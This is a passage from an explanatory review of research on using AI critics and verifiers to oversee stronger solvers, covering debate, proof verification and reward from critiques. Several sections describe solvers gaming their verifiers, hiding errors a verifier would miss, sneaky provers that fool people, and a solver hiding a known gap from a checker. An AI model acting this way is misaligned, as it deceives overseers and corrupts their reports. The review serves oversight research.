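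The critic's opening statement provided essentially all of the benefit. In the top three pairings, judges reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. With the Claude models, the later speeches raised the cost per puzzle from $0.76 for a single critique to about $1.55 for a full debate, with no measurable gain. A second, independent solver defending its own answer did not significantly help the judge in one test on code and made the judge worse in another.

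### When a critique helps

Every model in the study was better at checking answers than at producing them. Models that solved 60% to 74% of the problems classified 76% to 91% of answers correctly. But this advantage did not predict which judges would benefit from critiques, because a critic has nothing to add if checking is also easy for the judge. Judges gained more the further the critic's accuracy exceeded their own accuracy when working alone. That difference was close to zero in the two pairings that gained nothing.

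A further experiment supports this explanation. When the team replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the stronger Qwen3.5-122B, the gain from the critique fell from 18.5 to 4.6 points. The gain shrank because the stronger judge was much better than the weaker one without a critique, and no worse with one.

Elasky and colleagues suggest measuring the critic's advantage on a small labelled sample before relying on critiques. The rule is a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings, and a labelled sample would be hard to obtain for problems that nobody can check.

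In the pairings where critiques helped the judge, its macro-F1 with a critique came within 3 points of the critic's own. A judge that copied the critic's verdict would do about as well. Testing whether the written reasons mattered would have required a condition in which the judge saw only "agree" or "disagree".

### Missed errors and false alarms in the results

The study's counts also allow a test of the asymmetry. The percentages below are calculated from those counts, with the judge seeing the answer and the critic's opening statement:

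| Critic and judge | Wrong answers the critic passed | Wrong answers the judge passed | Right answers the critic rejected | Right answers the judge rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 27% | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 22% | 24% | 1% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 51% | 49% | 3% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 53% | 46% | 4% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 37% | 32% | 16% | 17% |

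As expected, the judges approved about as many wrong answers as their critics did. With critiques, the share of wrong answers approved was 35 points lower for the Qwen3.5-35B judge than when it worked alone, and about 20 points lower for the Gemini judge. The critics had also missed most of the wrong answers that the judges still approved.

There is little evidence that judges filter out false alarms. On the puzzles, the critics raised only three, too few to show whether the judges filter them out. On code, the judges rejected about as many right answers as the critics did. In one case, the critic traced a correct program by hand, left out the step that lowers a counter at the end of each loop, and concluded that the program printed −1 instead of 3. When the solver pointed out the omission, the critic repeated the same trace. Such a claim is specific, but a judge that can't run the program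 has to trace every line to refute it. A false claim about a puzzle is easier to test against the example grids.

The Claude judge's results show that a critique can matter even when it reports no error. Without a critique, the judge often rejected correct answers to puzzles it couldn't solve. With the critic's statement, its approval rate rose by 33 percentage points for correct answers and by 8.5 points for wrong ones. The critic's agreement made the judge more willing to approve answers, and in most cases those answers were correct.

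### Judges that verify, defer or rationalise

To see how the judges reached their verdicts, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus label the judges' written reasoning. A judge verifies when it does its own work, such as tracing the program or building a counterexample. It defers when it restates what the solver or critic claimed as if that were a check. It rationalises when it makes a plausible argument for a wrong verdict.

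In one verified case, a program had to build a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, but the program rejected only sums below n. Without a critic, the judge repeated the examples in the problem statement and approved the program. After the critic gave the correct minimum, the judge rederived it and tried n = 3 with s = 3. The smallest sum for three nodes is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so no such tree exists and the program should have rejected the input.

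The gpt-oss judge failed on a simpler case. The critic had noticed that a program gave the wrong output for n = 0, although it thought the program printed 0 when it actually printed 4. The correct output was 1. The judge wrote a table in which the program printed 1 because of a special rule for n = 0, but the program had no such rule. The judge approved the program with 99% confidence, although it could have checked this by reading the program's three lines.

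The three judges that benefited from critiques did their own checking in 78% to 100% of their correct verdicts, whatever the format. The other two checked less when given a critique. The rate fell from 67% with the answer alone to 16% with a critique for gpt-oss-20B, and from 61% to 25% for Qwen3-4B. The critique apparently replaced their own checking. These judges' critics were also no better than the judges themselves, so the study can't show which problem prevented a gain.

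The judges' mistakes had different causes. When gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B approved a wrong answer, they had nearly always deferred. On the puzzles, judges that approved a wrong answer had usually done some checking, but against the solver's version of the rule. One solver claimed that the output grid contained the input twice, along with two mirror images. The judge checked rows of the answer against that description and accepted them, although one of the example grids contradicted the description. Judges that rejected a correct answer had mostly rationalised. One overruled both the solver and the critic, citing a bug in the program that the preceding line prevents.

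These labels may be unreliable because no person checked them and the labelling model belongs to the same family as one of the judges. The large drops for gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B are more trustworthy than any single rate, since a consistent bias in the labels would affect every format.

### Which results involve people

All five judges in the debate study were models, so the study is not direct evidence about people. Marro and colleagues did use human judges to assess critiques, but these judges had advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science and could use any tool, including language models. They decided only whether a claimed error was real, and nobody compared their decisions with those of similar people who had no critique. Including preliminary experiments, they judged 186 claims in about 90 hours, or roughly half an hour each, so judging even a narrow claim can take considerable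 work.

The earlier human experiments are less encouraging than the results with models. CriticGPT did not significantly help programmers choose between two solutions, and Google DeepMind's fact-checkers often followed the assistant's reasoning when it was wrong. The evidence that critiques help a weaker judge make better final decisions therefore comes mainly from experiments with models.

### Errors that experts have marked

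Future experiments need solutions that a weak judge can't easily check but whose errors are known. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collects such solutions in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and Lojban, a constructed language. Experts marked where the errors were or explained them. For 191 graduate-level science questions, specialists, most with doctorates, revised flawed solutions so that the mistakes would fool a non-expert with a calculator and time to search the internet.

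The medical questions show why an unaided judge needs help. A clinician approved 92% of the correct solutions but also 56% of the flawed ones, and identified the actual problem in only 34% of the flawed solutions.

An updated version by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tests models as critics. They had to decide whether each solution was right and, if it was flawed, describe the error. Another model compared each description with the expert's. The table gives the best result by any model, with F1 for the decision and the percentage of flawed items in which the critic found the expert's error:

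| Material | Right or flawed (F1) | Error identified, best model | Error identified, human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 93.7 | 80.4% | 34.4% |
| Graduate-level science | 79.9 | 69.1% | – |
| University mathematics and science | 87.2 | 87.4% | – |
| Lojban grammar, by sentence | 90.3 | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| Arguments about programs, wrong conclusion | 97.0 | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| Arguments about programs, right conclusion | – | 40.1% | 26.4% |

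Critics that detected flawed solutions equally well could still differ in how well they explained the flaws. For example, GPT-4o was close to Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at deciding which science solutions were flawed, but much worse at identifying the error. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably score higher.

The two bottom rows concern whether a judge can check a critique. Experts read GPT-4's arguments about whether a program works, which are effectively critiques. They identified what was wrong with 60% of the arguments that reached the wrong conclusion, but only 26% of those that reached the right conclusion for a bad reason. Annotators found problems in half of the arguments with the right conclusion. Experts often disagreed with one another about these arguments, so some of the apparent failures may be differences of opinion. Even so, a judge who already agrees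 with a verdict seems likely to accept bad reasons for it.

Recchia and colleagues did not test whether critiques help a judge, but their scores can help in choosing models for such a test. Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model on several tasks, could judge the work of a stronger model that still makes mistakes. Suitable tasks include deciding whether a program is correct and identifying errors in medical or Lojban solutions. On legal questions, the Claude models identified errors well while o3-mini and GPT-4o did very poorly, so a Claude critic could assist either of them. But that set has only 40 solutions, so an experiment on it would give imprecise results.

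### When judge and critic share a blind spot

A critique can't help with an error that neither the critic nor the judge can detect. Models trained on similar data may have the same misconceptions. This is especially likely in the debate study, where the solver and critic are the same model and the judge is a closely related one. In at least 85% of the labelled cases where its critics approved a wrong answer, they had accepted the solver's framing of the problem. A judge that starts from the same framing will find their approval convincing.

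One reply is that models can miss an error on one occasion and find it on another. When the Qwen3.5-122B judge read critiques written by the same model, it still gained 4.6 points, although part of that gain may come from checking the answer twice. On the science questions in FindTheFlaws, the best critic identified 69% of the errors without help, while o3 identified 79% when given the correct solution. Models can therefore describe some of the errors they miss, which leaves room for better critics.

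A developer can also use critics from different model families, as Marro and colleagues did. This helps only as far as the families make different mistakes. A mistake that all the models share won't show up as a contradiction between surviving answers, but human experts can mark it. An experiment could give a weak judge critiques from its own family and from another, and count how many of the expert-marked errors the judge misses with each.

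## What happens when the solver is trained against the critic?

A critic's blind spots do more harm when its verdict is the solver's reward. If the critic only reviews finished work, an error it misses affects only the solution that contains it. In training, a flawed solution that the critic approves gets the same reward as a correct one, so the solver becomes more likely to write solutions with similar flaws.

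Developers accept this risk because many tasks, such as writing proofs, have no answer key, and people can't read the thousands of proofs a solver writes in training. A critic can supply the reward instead, but its accuracy then limits what the solver can learn, and people depend on it to catch bad reasoning they will never see.

### A solver that grades its own proofs

In DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues used their proof verifier to train a solver. The solver's main reward was the verifier's score for its proof (0, 0.5 or 1).

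The solver could repair flaws that the verifier pointed out. But when the team asked it to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found errors. They therefore made it submit a self-critique with every proof, ending in a score s′, and rewarded both parts:

R = R_format × (0.76 s + 0.24 R_Z), with R_Z = (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta.

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating of the self-critique. If the layout is right and R_meta is 1, the rewards are as follows:

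| Verifier's score for the proof | Solver's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a fatal error earns something, hiding it earns nothing, and repairing it before submission earns the most.

However, the self-critique is rewarded for agreeing with the verifier, which can be wrong. Suppose a proof has a fatal error that the verifier misses with probability q, giving the proof 1 instead of 0. If the self-critique rates the proof as correct, the solver's expected reward is q. If it reports the error, the expected reward is 0.76q + 0.24(1 − q). Reporting the error gives the higher expected reward only when q is below 0.5. Changing the reward weights would not move this threshold, because the proof's score is the same in both cases. Training therefore favours reporting errors that the verifier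 would probably catch and omitting those it would probably miss.

The solver and the verifier are also likely to share misconceptions because they are closely related. In each round, the team trained the verifier first and then started the solver from the verifier's weights. From the second round on, the verifier started from a model that combined solving and verifying skills.

### Refinement and search

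On hard problems, the solver often identifies flaws in its proof but reaches the 128,000-token response limit before it can fix them. The team then gives the proof and self-critique back to the solver for another attempt, and repeats this until the solver gives its proof full marks or has made eight attempts. On 31 problems from the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), proof scores rose with the number of attempts allowed. The proofs the solver rated highest also scored well above its average.

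These scores came from the verifier, so they partly measure how well the solver had learned to satisfy it. This also affects a comparison on 91 competition-style problems, where DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because neither of those models had trained against the verifier that graded them.

For the hardest problems, the team ran a much larger search in which the trained solver wrote both the proofs and the critiques. The search starts with 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each. In every round, it keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its critiques, preferring critiques that report errors. The solver writes a new proof from each pair, which gives 512 new proofs. The search ends after 16 rounds or when one proof passes all 64 critiques. If every new proof also gets 64 critiques, a full search takes more than half a million critiques for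 one problem.

If the critic has a 5% chance of catching a flaw on each independent check, about 4% of proofs with such a flaw pass all 64 checks. But the search considers thousands of proofs, and if 100 of them have flaws like this, the chance that at least one passes is about 98%. A proof with a flaw that the critic never notices always passes. Searching for proofs that satisfy a critic can therefore find flawed proofs that it accepts, even without further training.

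This makes human grading essential. Mathematical experts graded the highest-scoring proof for each competition problem:

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024, for North American undergraduates | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 118 of 120 |

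The first two results are at gold-medal level, and the best human score on that Putnam was 90. Every proof of a fully solved problem had passed all 64 checks. On the other problems, the solver usually identified real faults in its own proofs.

This is the best evidence that the verifier stayed reliable when the solver was trained against it. If the solver had mainly learned to fool the verifier, the experts should have found many wrong proofs that had passed the checks. But the sample is only 24 problems, and the scores are not official competition results. Shao and colleagues do not name the experts. Two of the competitions took place in 2024, so solutions to their problems may have been in the model's training data.

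### When critics label the data that trains critics

As the solver improves, its errors become subtler, and the verifier needs new labelled proofs to learn from. At first, experts scored the proofs. The team then helped them by supplying critiques that pointed to possible errors. In the last two training rounds, an automatic procedure replaced the experts:

1. The verifier writes n critiques of a proof.
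2. For each critique that reports an error, the model runs m checks of whether the error is real. The critique stands if most of them confirm it.
3. If at least k of the critiques with the lowest score stand, the proof gets that score. If no reported error stands, the proof gets 1. In any other case, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

Suppose n is 8 and k is 2. Five critiques approve a proof, one reports a minor error and two report a fatal gap in a lemma. If the checks confirm both reports of the gap, the label is 0. If they confirm only one, the proof is discarded or goes to an expert. If they reject all three reports, the label is 1.

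A proof is labeled 0 when several critiques report a specific error and further checks confirm it, and 1 when no error is confirmed. If every critique misses a flaw, the flawed proof enters the training data as an example of a complete one. Training then rewards the next verifier for approving it and the next solver for writing similar proofs.

No experts labelled proofs in the last two rounds, so the team presumably discarded the disputed ones, even though human judgement would have added the most there.

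Some human oversight remains. People wrote the scoring rules, labelled the proofs and critiques that trained the first models, compared some automatic labels with expert judgements and graded the competition proofs. They no longer judge whether each training proof is correct. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with the experts but give no rate of agreement.

The most informative audit would be for experts to read a random sample of proofs labelled 1, because checking only the errors that critics report would never uncover an error they all missed. A developer could also translate some of the proofs into Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every inference without relying on a critic's judgement. Someone would still have to confirm that the translation states the right theorem.

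### When scores rise and answers do not improve

The main worry is that a solver rewarded by a critic learns to write steps that look right. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) observed this with scalar step scorers in *VeriGate*. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter solver with the product of its step scores as the only reward, it solved 31.2% of GSM8K problems and 14.2% of MATH problems. The same solver rewarded for correct answers solved 71.1% and 39.8%. A 7-billion-parameter solver lost less than a point on each, so the damage can vary greatly between solvers.

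To see what the small solver had learned, the team scored its solutions with a second step scorer that had played no part in training:

| Training reward | Score from the scorer used in training | Score from the other scorer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of step scores | 0.508 | 0.033 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.201 | 0.142 | 1.6% |

The solver trained on step scores got far higher scores from the scorer it was trained on and far lower scores from the other one, but its answers were correct about equally often. A developer can compare the two scorers' results without an answer key, although this will miss any bias that both scorers share. A solver can also exploit a judge that writes critiques.

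VeriGate limits the problem by using step scores only when every solution in the group that GRPO compares is wrong, because the solver then can't learn anything from the answers alone. If a group has eight solutions and each has a 5% chance of being correct, all eight are wrong 66% of the time. For the small solver, every solution was wrong on 45.6% of the MATH training problems at the start and still on 39.9% after one pass through the data.

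In such a group, step j gets credit for its own score r and those of the steps after it:

cⱼ = rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + r_S,

where S is the number of steps. VeriGate then subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. As a result, the solver gains nothing from a change that raises every step's credit in the group by the same amount.

Across the six test sets, the small solver's average accuracy was 24.8% with answer rewards alone and 27.8% with VeriGate. The larger solver's average rose from 42.0% to 43.6%. Agrawal and colleagues report gains of about 20% and 12%, but they calculate these by averaging the relative gains on each test, so the larger solver's improvement on AIME from two problems solved out of 30 to three counts as a 50% gain.

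The answer check provided much of the protection. Without it, the small solver's accuracy on MATH fell from 41.6% to 34.0%. DeepSeekMath-V2 has no equivalent check, because its problems require proofs.

### Training the critic alongside the solver

If the critic is fixed while the solver trains against it, a flaw that gets past the critic once will keep getting past it. *RL Tango* (2025) instead alternates between training the solver and training the critic on the solver's latest work. The critic is a generative step verifier that judges every step and then the whole solution.

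The solver earns 1 for a correct final answer. It also earns 1/K for each step that the verifier approves and loses 1/K for each step it rejects, where K is the number of steps. A four-step solution with one rejected step gets 0.5 from the verifier, as does an eight-step solution with two, so the solver can't earn more just by splitting its work into more steps. The method turns both rewards into advantages relative to the group and combines them with a weight α:

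A = (1 − α) A_answer + α A_steps.

The verifier's reward depends mainly on whether it correctly judges the solver's final answer. Early in training, most answers were wrong, so the verifier learned to reject everything. The team fixed this by giving more weight to whichever outcome was rarer. If 10 solutions in 100 are correct, each correct one counts three times as much as an incorrect one.

Compared with training on answers alone, the method improved accuracy by an average of 25.5% in relative terms on five sets of competition math problems and 7.3% on four other reasoning tests. With GRPO, accuracy on AIME 2025 doubled.

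The team argues that a written verifier is harder to exploit than a scalar scorer because its verdicts vary between runs. This variation probably gives little protection, because over many solutions the solver still learns which steps the verifier approves on average, and any bias in that average remains. Regularly retraining the verifier should help more, since known answers can reveal solutions it wrongly approved. In DeepSeekMath-V2's last two rounds, only its own critics could identify such solutions.

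### Critiques that teach without setting the reward

A solver can also learn from critiques without being rewarded for pleasing a critic. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, trained models to write critiques of other answers and then tested them on solving problems. The training maximises

log p(c | x, y),

where x is the problem, y is an answer that may be wrong and c is a critique of it by GPT-4o. When tested, the model answers directly and writes no critique. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on six mathematics tests was as follows (per cent):

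| Training data, 50,000 examples each | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 37.8 |
| The original answers, many of them wrong | 35.1 |
| Answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 40.4 |
| Answers written by GPT-4o | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o's critiques of the original answers | 57.1 |

Only a little of the gain comes from critiques usually being longer than answers, since training on critiques of about the same length as the answers still gave 55.2%. GenRM's joint training was earlier evidence that critiques in the training data improve a solver, and here training on critiques alone worked better than training on good answers.

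The team inspected 50 of the critiques and found that about 20% misjudged a correct step, missed an error or explained something imprecisely. The models still learned from the critiques, even though some would mislead a reader, which supports the accuracy view. However, training on the critiques didn't make the models reliable critics of their own work. They did worse when they criticised and revised their own answers than when they answered directly.

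The results for *Stepwise Think-Critique*, in which one model criticises each of its own steps, are less clear. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 41.2% before training to 48.4%, but the trained model scored 48.5% when it left out the critiques, so writing them while solving did not improve accuracy. The improvement may come mostly from the reward for correct answers, which the model also received.

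The same team tried using the model's verdicts on its own steps as an extra reward. Accuracy on a single attempt rose by 1.2 points, while the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts fell by 0.5 points. The team did not consider this a robust gain. The critic may have been too lenient to help, since it rejected only 42.6% of wrong final answers on average. In one example, it approved a step that converted 3 million parsecs to 3,000.

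### A weak critic and a strong solver

Researchers have also tested whether a weaker model's critiques can improve a stronger one. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) present this as a form of oversight. They argue that a weak supervisor who can't solve a problem or judge an answer may still give useful advice, such as to check a boundary case.

The strong model answered a question, the weak model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. On 60 AIME problems, an 8-billion-parameter solver scored 71.67% alone and 75.00% after critiques from a 1.7-billion-parameter model, which scored only 40% by itself. The gain was two problems, from 43 to 45.

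The experiment also has no condition in which the strong model revises without a critique, so a second look may explain some of the gain. Another of their tests suggests that it can. For each question, they looked for a critique that had made the strong model change a right answer to a wrong one, and reused it in all 16 attempts. The table shows how often at least one of the 16 answers was right (per cent):

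| Test | No revision | Revision with the weak model's critiques | Revision with a harmful critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 77.8 | 90.8 | 88.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 83.8 | 90.4 | 83.3 |

On the instruction test, almost four fifths of the gain remained even with the harmful critiques, so most of it probably came from the act of revising, whatever the critique said. On science questions, the harmful critiques removed the gain entirely, which suggests that their content mattered there.

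Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to behave as if it had received a critique. The training reduces

Σₜ KL( p(next word | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ p(next word | x, f, y₍<t₎) ),

where x is the question, y₍<t₎ is the answer up to word t, f is the critique and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first set comes from the model without the critique and the second from the same model with it. Accuracy on instructions rose from 61.6% to 68.7% at its best. Accuracy on 121 science questions rose from 38.2% to a best of 42.7% but ended at 39.3%.

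The training is less like oversight than the paper's framing implies. It keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct, which requires a way to check answers, but the paper's motivation is that such checks may not exist. There is also no judge making a decision. The strong model can use or ignore the critic's advice, and the researchers measure the strong model's accuracy. The results show that a weak critic can help a solver that is trying to answer correctly, but not that it would catch a solver whose work only looks right.

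### Training solvers to be checkable

A developer can also train the solver to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They found that training a solver only for correct answers made its solutions harder for people to evaluate in limited time.

Their method trains a small verifier and a larger solver in turn. The verifier scores how convincing a solution is, without writing a critique. The solver is assigned either a helpful role, in which it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, or a sneaky role, in which it should write wrong solutions that convince it. A solution whose correctness matches the role always earns more reward than one whose correctness doesn't, and among matching solutions, more convincing ones earn more.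 For example, the reward could be 1 + v for a matching solution and 0 for any other, where v is the verifier's score between 0 and 1.

The sneaky role gives the verifier hard examples of wrong solutions, much as OpenAI's contractors inserted bugs to train CriticGPT. Over the training rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful solver became more accurate. People also judged the helpful solutions more accurately, although the solver had trained only against a small model.

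After training, the helpful solver was still less accurate than one trained only for correct answers, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. People also became worse at spotting the sneaky solutions, so the training that makes honest work easier to check also produces a model that is better at deceiving people. Like VeriGate and RL Tango, the method needs known answers to tell which solutions are wrong.

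DeepSeekMath-V2 applies some of the same pressure without using known answers. Its rubric lowers the score of a generally correct proof that omits details, and its instructions call for proofs that are easy to follow. The contest results don't show whether this made the proofs easier for people to check.

### Submitted solutions and private reasoning

A reasoning model writes a private chain of thought before it answers, and this is separate from the solution it submits. In DeepSeekMath-V2, the critic grades the proof and self-critique in the solver's final response. In Stepwise Think-Critique, the critiques assess the reasoning steps that lead to the answer, and the experiment with an extra step reward trained that reasoning directly.

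A solver's chain of thought can show how it arrived at its solution, including problems that the submitted proof hides. Suppose a solver can't prove a lemma. It writes in its private reasoning that the lemma may be false but the checker probably won't notice, then writes in the submitted proof that the lemma clearly holds. A person or monitoring model that reads the private reasoning learns about the gap immediately, but a critic that reads only the proof has to find it unaided.

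If the critic also graded the private reasoning, it would penalise the sentence about the checker. The solver could avoid the penalty by proving the lemma, but it would be easier to leave the sentence out. The proof would then still have the gap, without the clearest sign of it. This is the reason to keep automated graders from seeing the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. The chain of thought is more useful as evidence if the solver has never been rewarded for making it look good.

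Hiding the solver's private reasoning from the grader gives only partial protection. The same model writes the private reasoning and the solution, so habits it learns from having its solutions graded may carry over to its reasoning. Hiding the reasoning also gives up some of the benefit of step rewards, since most of a reasoning model's steps are there. The safety argument that Lightman's team made for step rewards is stronger for steps the solver submits for review than for private reasoning that people want to use as evidence.
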